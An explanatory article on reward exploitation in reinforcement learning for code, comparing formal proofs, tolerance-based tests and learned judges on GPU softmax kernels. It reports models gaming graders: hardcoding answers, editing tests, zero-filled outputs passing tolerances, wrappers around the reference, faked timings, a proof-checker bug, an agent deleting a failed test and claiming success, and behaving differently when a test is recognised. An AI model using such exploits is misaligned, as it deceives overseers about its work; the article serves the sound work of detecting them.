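# Combining formal checks, numerical tests and learned judges to detect reward exploitation

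## Reward exploitation and the problem of knowing the right answer

In reinforcement learning, a computer model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it heavily for mathematics and programming because another program can grade the work. A script can run code against tests, or compare a number with an answer key, thousands of times an hour.

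Reward exploitation happens when a model passes the grading script but fails the task the script is meant to check. Developers try to catch it with three kinds of checker. Exact checkers decide or prove a stated property without tolerances or sampling. Numerical tests run a submission on chosen inputs and accept outputs close enough to a reference. Learned judges are language models that read the work, or the record of how it was produced, and give a verdict. Any of these can serve as a gate, a check that a submission must pass before it earns reward or is accepted.

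### How checked rewards train a model

One widely used recipe is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy (the usual name for the model in training, seen as a source of submissions) writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight. The checker scores each answer. The procedure then turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

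$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If two answers pass and score 1 while six fail and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the word-pieces in the passing answers and lowers it for those in the failing ones, with a cap on how far a single update can move the model. When all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Older methods needed a second neural network to estimate the expected score. This method uses the group's average instead, so it needs less computation.

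The formula uses only scores, so how an answer earned its score doesn't affect its advantage. If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one other attempt passes by a trick, that attempt's advantage is about +2.65, more than either honest success received in the group with two passes.

### What counts as exploitation, and how common it is

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "reward hacking", the more common name for reward exploitation, as maximizing a score without performing the intended task. For example, a task might ask for a function that finds the shortest route between two cities, and the gate might run that function on ten maps. A submission with the ten expected answers written into it passes but is useless on an eleventh map. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides a coding environment where agents can easily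 do this or edit the test files instead. The definition doesn't require intent, and a model that stumbles on the stored answers earns the same reward as one that sets out the plan in its written reasoning.

How often current models exploit rewards depends heavily on the model and on who measures it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety company, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models with reports dated November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, gives rates from the high end of the table, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and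 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

Each scenario variant behind those numbers ran only five times, and the interval around the 4.1% score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a scorer. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

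Other counts are higher. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's list. In one scenario designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognizable test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

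*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) individually audited the runs of 22 models on security tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt didn't warn against it. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The 37.1% is a share of passes, while Gray Swan's figures are shares of all runs, so they can't be compared directly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 older models working with tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

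Data from ordinary use allow a rougher comparison. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent removed a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. The agent had no training reward to gain, but a user who trusted its report would have accepted incomplete work.

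These rates all depend on someone being able to tell a cheating run from an honest one. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the marks looked like bugs in the grader. Only a closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

### The oracle problem

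Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect program behavior; the term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. Generating inputs for a program is easier than knowing what the program should do with them. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the field, describes the second task as comparatively neglected and less well solved.

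Often no oracle exists. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs", which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Examples include weather simulations and programs that compute a previously unknown constant. One remedy, from Davis and Weyuker, is a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another language. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may share a mistake even when they agree.

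Barr and colleagues sort the literature into four groups. In the last, which they label "no test oracle", a person is the final judge. The three kinds of checker fit into these groups roughly as follows.

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Nearest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program must do | Exact checkers |
| Derived | Another version of the program, its documentation, or its other runs | Numerical tests against a reference; metamorphic relations, which link the outputs of related runs |
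| Implicit | Faults that need no specification, such as a crash or a deadlock | The compile-and-run step before most numerical tests |
| Human | A person's knowledge of what the program is for | Learned judges, in the person's place |

The fit is loose, since an exact checker can look for an implicit fault, such as two parallel threads writing to the same memory at once, and a learned judge can be given a specification. Still, the table shows why designers want more than one checker. Formal specifications are rare and go out of date quickly. A reference program covers only the inputs it is run on. Human readers may know about informal expectations and norms that appear in no document, but hiring them to grade millions of submissions costs too much, which is the main reason for using a language model instead.

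### False accepts and false rejects

Barr and colleagues define the two possible errors precisely. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts a test run $a$, and let $G(a)$ mean that the run is correct. $G$ is the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. The oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. In general no oracle is both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* concludes that oracles are heuristics, which are useful for making decisions but sometimes wrong.

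The gate breaches soundness when it passes a wrong or exploiting submission (a false accept) and completeness when it refuses a correct and honest one (a false reject). The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are more familiar, but their meanings are reversed between two bodies of research. In work on verifiers, a positive result means that the answer passed, so a false positive is a wrong answer that was accepted. In work on detecting exploits, a positive result means that the submission was flagged, so a false positive is an honest submission that was flagged. peralice used the term in this second sense when first suspecting the grader of false positives. A reader who applies the wrong sense to a "5% false positive rate" will confuse the rate of false accepts with the rate of false rejects.

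Error rates also depend on the denominator. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are correct, a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones will pass 45 incorrect submissions and 90 correct ones. A third of the rewarded submissions are then incorrect, even though the gate rejects 95% of incorrect submissions.

Some oracles return a probability instead of a yes or no, and a learned judge that gives scores can work this way. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle probabilistically sound if it accepts a run clearly more than half the time only when the run is correct. Repeated queries can then establish whether a run is correct to any desired level of confidence. However, the condition must hold for every submission. If an exploit fools a judge nine times in ten, asking the judge again will usually produce the same wrong answer.

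### The running example: softmax on a graphics processor

Researchers have used all three kinds of checker on GPU kernels, which makes them a good case for comparing the checkers' errors. A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs in parallel across thousands of threads. AI systems spend most of their computing time running kernels, so faster ones save money, and developers would like language models to write them.

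The task that will recur is softmax, an operation that turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the entry in row $i$ and column $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_{ij}-m_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_{ik}-m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \max_k x_{ik}$$

The row (1, 2, 3) becomes roughly (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). Subtracting the row's maximum $m_i$ doesn't change the result, because $m_i$ cancels, but it keeps the exponentials small enough to store. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a number as large as $e^{89}$. On a large matrix, a plain implementation reads each row three times, once to find the maximum, once to add up the exponentials and once to divide. Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so a legitimate speedup comes from reading less. For instance, "online softmax" finds the maximum and the sum in a single pass, rescaling the running sum whenever it reaches a larger entry.

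A benchmark called KernelBench supplies the grading. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, assembled 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task consists of a reference program in PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning, together with a function that generates inputs of a fixed shape and random values. The model must write a replacement that does the same thing faster. The grading script runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then times them, with three warm-up runs followed by 100 measured ones, and divides the reference's average time by the replacement's to get the speedup. The headline score is

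$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

or, in words, the fraction of the $N$ tasks on which the replacement is correct and more than $p$ times as fast. A correct softmax that takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes 2 counts toward $\text{fast}_1$ but not toward $\text{fast}_2$. KernelBench is only an evaluation, but a training run can use the same script as its gate and pay a reward for each correct kernel that beats the threshold.

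Ouyang and colleagues test kernels on five inputs rather than proving them correct because no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. To check whether five inputs were enough, they tested 100 generated kernels on both the five inputs and a larger set of 100. Fifty kernels passed on every input in both sets, 19 gave wrong values on every input, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned outputs of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. This is decent evidence that five inputs catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about a policy trained against those five inputs, because training rewards programs that are correct on them even if they fail on others.

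The comparison also needs a tolerance, because computers round as they add, and two correct programs that sum a row in different orders disagree in the last digits. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ to reflect the needs of production use. Most of the correct outputs for a long softmax row are close to zero, so a loose tolerance catches few errors there.

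Even a perfect comparison of outputs would miss some failures. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably suggest speedup thresholds below 1 for training, because matching a fraction of PyTorch's speed is already an achievement. A submission that passes the matrix to PyTorch's own softmax would clear such a threshold and return correct numbers on every input, but it would contain no new kernel. *The FM Agent* reports a separate check for this, which verified that its kernels, apart from the launching code, did not depend on ATen, PyTorch's built-in library of tensor operations.

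## Exact checkers: what they prove and what lies outside the proof

A test covers only the inputs that somebody runs. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) argues that no amount of testing can therefore suffice against an adversarial author. Suppose a softmax kernel returns correct results unless its input contains one particular 64-bit pattern. If a random input contains the pattern with probability $2^{-64}$, a million tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of exposing the flaw. If the tester adds more runs, the kernel's author can easily lengthen the pattern.

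A policy in training is usually less adversarial. A hidden trigger earns it no extra reward, because the tests never reach the trigger. A shortcut does earn more if it saves time on every run and fails only on inputs the tests don't cover, such as unusual matrix sizes. As Martínez and Sorensen argue more broadly, any difference between the test and the true specification can be exploited, and patching the known exploits leaves the unknown ones. They also found incorrect softmax kernels that pass KernelBench's tests. They propose requiring a proof, which covers every input.

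### From statement to verdict

An exact check starts with a formal statement of the task, such as the softmax formula and the shape of the matrix. A translator turns the submission into a formal model, which describes mathematically what each instruction does to memory. A person, a language model or an algorithm then tries to prove that the formal model satisfies the statement. The verdict is "proved", "refuted" or "undecided".

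Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, spell out the statement for GPU kernels. Let $S$ be the function that the task asks for and $K$ the submitted program, running on a model of the graphics processor. The program is equivalent to the task if

$$\forall x\ \forall \sigma:\quad \text{In}(\sigma, x)\ \Rightarrow\ K(\sigma)\ \text{finishes}\ \wedge\ \text{Out}(K(\sigma)) = S(x)$$

Here $x$ is an input and $\sigma$ is a complete starting state of the memory. $\text{In}(\sigma,x)$ means that memory holds $x$ in the agreed place, and $\text{Out}$ reads the result from the agreed place. The formula covers every starting state that holds the input, whatever the rest of the memory contains. This rules out a documented KernelBench exploit in which a program computes nothing and returns the reference's answer, left in memory from an earlier run.

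The proof step can be fully automatic. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that compares a submission with a trusted reference program. Both must be in PTX, the low-level code into which NVIDIA's compiler translates GPU programs. Volta runs each program on symbols instead of numbers. It runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, where threads wait for each other, then moves to the next, recording every memory location each thread reads or writes. If two threads use the same location with no barrier between them, and at least one writes to it, Volta reports a data race, a bug that can make the result depend on which thread gets there first. If there is no race, one run is enough, because every other order of the threads would give the same result. Driscoll and colleagues proved this, with a computer-checked proof of the key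 step.

The symbolic run produces a formula for each output. For a row with two entries, a plain softmax gives $e^{x_0}/(e^{x_0}+e^{x_1})$ as its first output. Online softmax, the single-pass version, gives $e^{x_0-M}/(e^{x_0-M}+e^{x_1-M})$, where $M$ is the larger entry. To compare the two fractions, Volta can cross-multiply, subtract and collect the terms that have the same exponent:

$$e^{x_0}\left(e^{x_0-M}+e^{x_1-M}\right) - e^{x_0-M}\left(e^{x_0}+e^{x_1}\right) = (1-1)\,e^{2x_0-M} + (1-1)\,e^{x_0+x_1-M} = 0$$

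Every coefficient is zero, so the two programs agree on all inputs. If any coefficient were nonzero, the programs would differ on some input. Driscoll and colleagues prove that a sum $\sum_i p_i(x)\,e^{h_i(x)}$ is zero everywhere only if every $p_i$ is zero, provided that the $p_i$ and $h_i$ are polynomials, no two $h_i$ are the same and no $h_i$ has a constant term. If some $p_i$ were nonzero, the fastest-growing exponential would eventually outgrow the other terms.

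### Soundness, completeness and the undecided verdict

Barr and colleagues' two properties, soundness and completeness, apply here, but relative to the formal statement. Volta is sound because it accepts two programs only if they are equivalent. It is also complete for a defined class of programs, since it accepts every equivalent pair in that class. The completeness proof covers formulas built from addition, multiplication and exponentials, but not exponentials inside other exponentials, which would arise if one softmax fed into another.

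No checker can be both sound and complete for all programs, so a sound one will sometimes fail to reach an answer. Driscoll and colleagues gave their equations to Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver. It settled all 18 cases without exponentials but returned "unknown" for three versions of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the attention operation in language models. When they added the rule $e^x e^y = e^{x+y}$, Z3 still reached no answer and ran for about five minutes instead of three seconds.

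Undecided verdicts also come from unstable solvers. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a correct matrix-multiplication loop that added four products at each step. The verifier couldn't prove this loop safe, but it could prove a version that added only two. The team eventually proved the full loop safe by manually restricting the facts that the solver considered. Problems of this kind affected 17 of the 100 GPU kernels that they tried to verify.

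If a training gate accepts submissions the checker cannot decide, the policy can earn reward by writing programs too complicated to check. If the gate rejects them, some correct programs fail, and training pushes the policy away from them. Zhang and colleagues chose rejection for LARK, but they say that a rejection "makes no claim" about the program. A training script that gives every rejection a score of zero treats those programs as if they had been shown to be wrong.

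### Five designs for GPU kernels

Volta works without a language model and took less than three minutes on each comparison that Driscoll and colleagues tried. It found data races in three of the seven programs in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. While verifying a convolution program written by language models, Driscoll and colleagues also found reads past the end of an array. Current GPUs tolerate such reads, so tests pass, and NVIDIA's error-checking tool can miss them.

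ProofWright has a language model annotate an existing program with claims about which memory each thread may read or write. A program verifier called VerCors then checks the claims. Using ProofWright, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that programs for 74 of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks were safe, meaning free of data races and illegal memory accesses. Proofs that the program computes the right function covered only 14 tasks, all of them simple operations in which each thread produces one output element. A safety proof doesn't rule out reward exploitation, because a program that fills its output with zeros can be safe.

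Martínez and Sorensen instead have agents write the program in Kuiper, a verified language, from the start. Kuiper's type system rules out memory errors and data races, and a program can also include a proof that it meets its specification. A translator then converts the verified program into CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language. Claude models, working with a human reviewer, produced verified solutions to all 100 single-operation tasks, including softmax. The solutions aren't yet competitive with hand-tuned code on speed.

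LARK instead verifies existing low-level code in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs, in which a small core program checks each step of a proof. The task fixes the theorem before the GPU kernel is provided, so the agents that write the proof can't change what they must prove. With the language model GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of 12 single-operation programs in PTX. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five more complex programs. The successful GLM 5.3 proofs used an average of 315 million input tokens each, which is far too many for a routine training reward.

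Zhang and colleagues also introduced small errors into verified programs, and LARK rejected all 42 broken versions. A checker that rejects everything would get the same score, so the reasons for rejection are more informative. In 10 cases LARK refuted the claim that the program had no data races, and in 18 an agent's analysis found that the program computed a different function. Static checks rejected another 11.

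*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses Lean to prove that a program computes the right function and VerCors to prove that it is safe. Within five attempts on each of 30 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 proved the function correct on all 30, safety on 23, and both for the same program on 22. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 18, 23 and 11. The Lean proof depends on the safety proof because it treats the parallel program as if its threads ran one after another, which is valid only if the program has no data races. For eight of Opus 5's tasks, the Lean proof therefore rested on an unproved assumption.

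Each design leaves something for people to take on trust:

| Design | Numbers in the proof | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Real numbers | The reference program; Volta's own code; the assumption that all blocks of threads behave like the first, the only one it compares |
| ProofWright | Integers or real numbers | VerCors and its solver; a language model's translation of the specification into annotations, which the researchers checked by hand |
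| Kuiper | Exact floating-point numbers for simple operations, real numbers for the rest | The specification; the verifier and its solver; the translation to CUDA; short connecting programs; a few steps that still lack proofs |
| LARK | Real numbers | The model of the processor; an agent-written Lean version of the PyTorch operation, which the researchers tested; a standard result about race-free programs; Lean |
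| Lean and VerCors | 32-bit floating-point numbers | The translator from CUDA to Lean; the solvers' answers; the assumption that both programs use the same exponential function |

All five also depend on the compiler and hardware beneath the code they verify. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that verifiers and solvers have had bugs, but argue that every program shares these tools, so experts can keep examining the same ones, whereas each benchmark needs its own tolerances and reference code.

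### When the statement is wrong

Martínez and Sorensen accept the objection that proof moves the problem into the statement being proved. An agent could still write a specification that doesn't capture the task, or insert a command that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. They scan the text for such commands, and they argue that specifications are short and reusable enough for a person to review once. For example, the softmax formula fits on one line, while a fast program that computes it may take hundreds.

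Mathematics offers evidence on how often people get short statements wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of problems stated in Lean, in 13 variants with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. A machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem, confirmed the fault in 398 of them. Many of the others are warnings about risky notation. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can silently change what a problem means. Several variants contain the same problems, so neither the 4,833 findings nor the 398 confirmed faults give an error rate.

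Individual cases show that this specification gap, the difference between what a checker verifies and what the designer wanted, causes errors in both directions. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds. Its Lean statement left out the second part, so a proof of the inequality alone earned full credit. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem had a worse flaw. It described $N$ as the smallest number with a certain property by assuming that no smaller number had it, but it was easy to prove in Lean that one did. Because the assumptions contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics. Statements whose assumptions cannot all be satisfied are called vacuous.

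Other faults make an honest solution impossible. One ProverBench problem states the solution of an equation with two of the solution's variables swapped, so its Lean statement is false and a sound checker will reject every attempted proof. During training, only an exploit could earn reward on that problem, and GRPO's group comparison would strongly reinforce that exploit.

A program and the statement it is checked against can also share a mistake. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can be written as $(x+|x|)/2$. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, both the program and its annotation have $x+|x|/2$, which turns 2 into 3. This may be only a typo in the paper, but a verifier that compared the two would find no mismatch.

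Who writes the statement therefore matters a great deal if whoever writes it has a reason to cheat. In both ProofWright and Browne and colleagues' system, a language model chooses some of the preconditions, the circumstances in which the proof has to hold. Narrower preconditions make a proof easier, and impossible ones make it trivial. Chatterjee and colleagues ran basic checks for impossible preconditions. Browne and colleagues told their agent to choose the weakest reasonable ones, but their workflow doesn't enforce this. LARK's preconditions come from the task, and a Lean proof shows that some memory state always satisfies them. That seems the safest arrangement for training, although it still depends on a correct description of the task.

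The audit's findings probably apply better to mathematics than to GPU kernels. A new mathematics problem usually needs a new statement, and nobody can review thousands of them closely. Careful review is more feasible for KernelBench because it has far fewer tasks, many built from the same operations, and a training run would reuse each specification for many submissions.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

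Most of these proofs treat the numbers in a program as real numbers with unlimited precision, so a program can fail on a GPU even when the proof about it is valid. For example, Volta proves that the plain softmax formula is equivalent to the version that subtracts the row's maximum, which is true over the real numbers. But if a row contains an entry of 90, the exponential of 90 overflows the GPU's 32-bit format, so the plain program divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number").

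Kuiper's proofs for softmax, matrix multiplication and most other tasks establish that the output approximates the correct real number, but they don't bound the error. Martínez and Sorensen describe a matrix multiplication that satisfied its formal specification, but whose plain running sum failed KernelBench's tolerance. They switched to a method that tracks and corrects rounding errors, and the new program satisfied the same specification and passed KernelBench.

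Volta treats a conversion between number formats as if it changed nothing, so a submission that secretly computes in 16 bits instead of 32 produces the same symbolic formula as an honest one. Lower precision is usually faster, so a policy rewarded for speed has an incentive to exploit this gap. LARK addresses it by running an ordinary test on the GPU and reporting the test's tolerance next to the theorem.

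Browne and colleagues avoid the problem by reasoning about 32-bit numbers directly. In one softmax task, GPT-5.6 Terra found the row's maximum with a library function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference passes NaN on to the output. This matters in practice because NaN often signals an earlier fault in a computation. The checker rejected the program in all five attempts. It also caught a ReLU that returned negative zero where the reference returns positive zero, a difference hardly any user would notice.

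Exact checkers can reject legitimate optimizations, though. Browne and colleagues make the order of addition part of the specification, so a program that adds the same numbers in a faster order won't match. They also can't use the rule $e^a e^b = e^{a+b}$, because rounding breaks it. Online softmax relies on that rule when it rescales its running sum, so it would fail here even though Volta can prove it. Driscoll and colleagues chose real numbers because they expected a strict floating-point checker to reject many heavily optimized programs.

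Proving a bound on the error would be a compromise. Martínez and Sorensen call this interesting future research. Driscoll and colleagues are more skeptical, because contrived inputs make the worst-case error of a reordered sum so large that the bound isn't informative.

### Programs that the checker can't handle

Volta requires the thread count, array sizes, memory addresses and outcome of every branch to be known before the program runs. Matrix multiplication usually meets these conditions. Sorting doesn't, because each comparison determines what happens next, and neither does picking the largest few values from a list. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which many normalization operations need.

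The other systems have similar gaps. VerCors doesn't model tensor cores, the circuits that GPUs use for fast matrix multiplication. LARK doesn't accept programs that use atomic operations, asynchronous copying or several compact number formats. High-performance programs commonly use such features, so a gate that rejects them would produce false rejects among the fast programs that developers want. A policy could then learn to write slower code that the checker accepts.

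A checker can reject a correct program even when it supports every instruction the program uses. Browne and colleagues' system rejected a ReLU that agreed with the reference on every input, because its automation couldn't show that the two ways of writing it were equivalent. LARK rejected a softmax program from llm.c, an open-source project for training language models. In that program, a thread reads a neighboring cell while another thread may be writing to it, then discards the value. This is a real data race, but it never affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues accept such rejections in exchange for never certifying a program with a race.

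The llm.c program was one of ten taken from open-source libraries, and LARK verified the other nine. The code had to be adapted before verification, and in nine of the ten programs the changes affected what the program does, for example by reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The theorems apply to the adapted programs, so someone still has to decide whether the differences matter for the originals.

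### Everything around the program

A proof also depends on the software that checks it. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let one search command report success without producing a theorem checked by Lean's core. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, to this bug. They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Other weak points include an added axiom that assumes the conclusion, and a command that accepts the result of compiled code without checking it in the core. The Lean community has since released a stricter evaluator that limits the permitted axioms and forbids unsafe commands, but it might not catch a bug like the one in the search command.

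Early in their project, Martínez and Sorensen found that agents repeatedly avoided the verified code. The agents submitted wrappers that called the PyTorch reference, connecting programs that bypassed the verified GPU kernel, and test scripts with tolerances adjusted until the output passed. A proof about the kernel is useless if the benchmark runs a different program. Martínez and Sorensen banned these tactics in writing, required every solution to use KernelBench's own test script, and had a person review the result.

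Timing also lies outside an equivalence proof, which establishes only what a program outputs. A program can compute the right answer and still record a falsely short time, for instance by moving work to a separate queue that the timer doesn't wait for. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs that passed KernelBench's checks showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the evaluation code. Excluding the affected tasks reduced the overall speedup from 3.13 to 1.49.

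## Numerical tests with a tolerance: how the threshold creates errors both ways

A numerical test needs neither a formal statement nor a model of the processor, only a reference program and a rule for how close the outputs must be. KernelBench uses a standard PyTorch function, allclose, which accepts a submission if every entry of its output satisfies

$$|\text{output} - \text{reference}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|\text{reference}|$$

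The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every entry, while the relative part, set by rtol, grows with the size of the correct value. KernelBench sets both atol and rtol to $10^{-4}$ for 32-bit numbers and $10^{-2}$ for 16-bit ones, according to code quoted in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026).

The rule includes an absolute tolerance because relative errors become meaningless near zero. If the correct value is 0, any rounding error is infinitely large relative to it. When Agarwal and colleagues checked their own results, a formula that divided by a number close to zero made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of $10^{11}$. However, an absolute tolerance only makes sense if someone knows roughly how large the correct answers are.

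### Why correct programs disagree

Correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders can give different sums, because a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. GPU programs add in many different orders because thousands of threads each sum part of a row before combining the parts. PyTorch's documentation warns that the same operation may use a different order or precision on different backends, the libraries and devices that carry it out.

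Let $\varepsilon = 2^{-23} \approx 1.2\times10^{-7}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number. In the worst case, every rounding error has the same sign, and the relative error of a sum of $N$ positive terms grows roughly like $\varepsilon N$. If errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they largely cancel and the relative error grows roughly like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, just as a random walk of $N$ steps usually ends about $\sqrt{N}$ steps from its start. For a million terms, the relative error is about 12% in the worst case and 0.012% when the errors largely cancel.

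*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) uses this kind of probabilistic analysis to set a separate error bound for each entry of a program's output, and states the assumption about cancelling errors. A test based on the worst case would almost never reject a correct program, but it would miss large mistakes in long sums.

### When the tolerance is larger than the answer

KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows and $N = 393{,}216$ columns of random numbers between 0 and 1. The exponential of each entry lies between 1 and $e$, so the exponentials in a row add up to at least $N$. Every correct output therefore satisfies

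$$0 < y_{ij} < \frac{e}{N} \approx 7\times10^{-6}$$

and a typical one is about $2.5\times10^{-6}$. The 32-bit tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is 40 times larger than that. A submission that fills the output with zeros is never off by more than $7\times10^{-6}$, so it passes.

Martínez and Sorensen also found three less blatantly wrong softmax kernels that pass the test. One lacked a barrier between threads, one skipped half the output positions in its last loop, and one stored every value one place too far right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct values are larger, the last two produced errors of $7.7\times10^{-4}$ and $6.5\times10^{-4}$, which would fail the test at the same tolerance.

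Language models produce such kernels even without training pressure to do so. Agarwal and colleagues found two among their own results, both graded at the looser 16-bit tolerance. The first applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a 1.741x speedup, and for two days they treated it as their best result. The second wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup. They investigated it only because a speedup that large is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory speed. A matrix of zeros passes the 16-bit tolerance on four of the 60 tasks they examined and the 32-bit tolerance on two.

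One proposed test divides the overall error by the overall size of the correct output and rejects any result above 2%. A matrix of zeros has an error of exactly 100%, so it fails. The proposal also includes measuring how much of the output the kernel wrote, and checking that softmax rows add up to 1, which can be done without a reference program.

### When rounding is larger than the tolerance

KernelBench's fourth task multiplies a matrix by a vector with $2^{20}$ entries. Martínez and Sorensen submitted the textbook solution, which adds up the products from left to right. The checker rejected it because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. This is the running-sum failure mentioned earlier. Their fix, an error-correcting method called Kahan summation, cut the maximum difference to about 0.03.

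Martínez and Sorensen describe the correct outputs as being "of order one", which seems to be a slip. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as is standard in KernelBench, the average product is 1/4 and each output is about 262,000. The textbook kernel's error of 53.5 is then only 0.02% of the output. Neighboring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.03 apart, which matches the difference that remained after Kahan summation. The $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ estimate gives an error of around 32, but the rule allows only $10^{-4} + 10^{-4}\times 262{,}000 \approx 26$, so ordinary rounding is enough to make a correct kernel fail.

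Reduced precision causes similar false rejects. Martínez and Sorensen tested five matrix multiplications that models had written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. All five failed at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ and passed at $10^{-3}$. By default, Triton rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to TF32, a format that stores 10 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. At full precision, all five kernels passed at $10^{-4}$ but ran considerably slower.

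Martínez and Sorensen consider both versions defensible. This is a problem for a designer worried about reward exploitation, because a model that switches to TF32 for speed might be following normal practice or might be giving up precision that the user cares about. Moving the threshold changes the verdict but doesn't settle which of these happened, so the task has to state which precision it requires.

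### Changing the inputs

Another remedy is to keep the comparison and vary the inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, run each kernel on four versions of the usual random inputs:

- the original values
- the values multiplied by 3, which can expose overflow and accumulated rounding error
- the values multiplied by 0.01, which can expose trouble near zero
- the values multiplied by −1, which exposes code that works only for positive numbers

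A kernel has to pass on all four. Seven models each made five attempts at each of KernelBench's 250 tasks. On 35 tasks (14%), at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. The study's other correction, which lets the PyTorch baseline use TF32 too, also affected six of these tasks (2.4% of the 250), while the hidden tests alone affected the other 29 (11.6%). A task counts if any of the seven models failed on it, so the share of failing kernels could be much lower.

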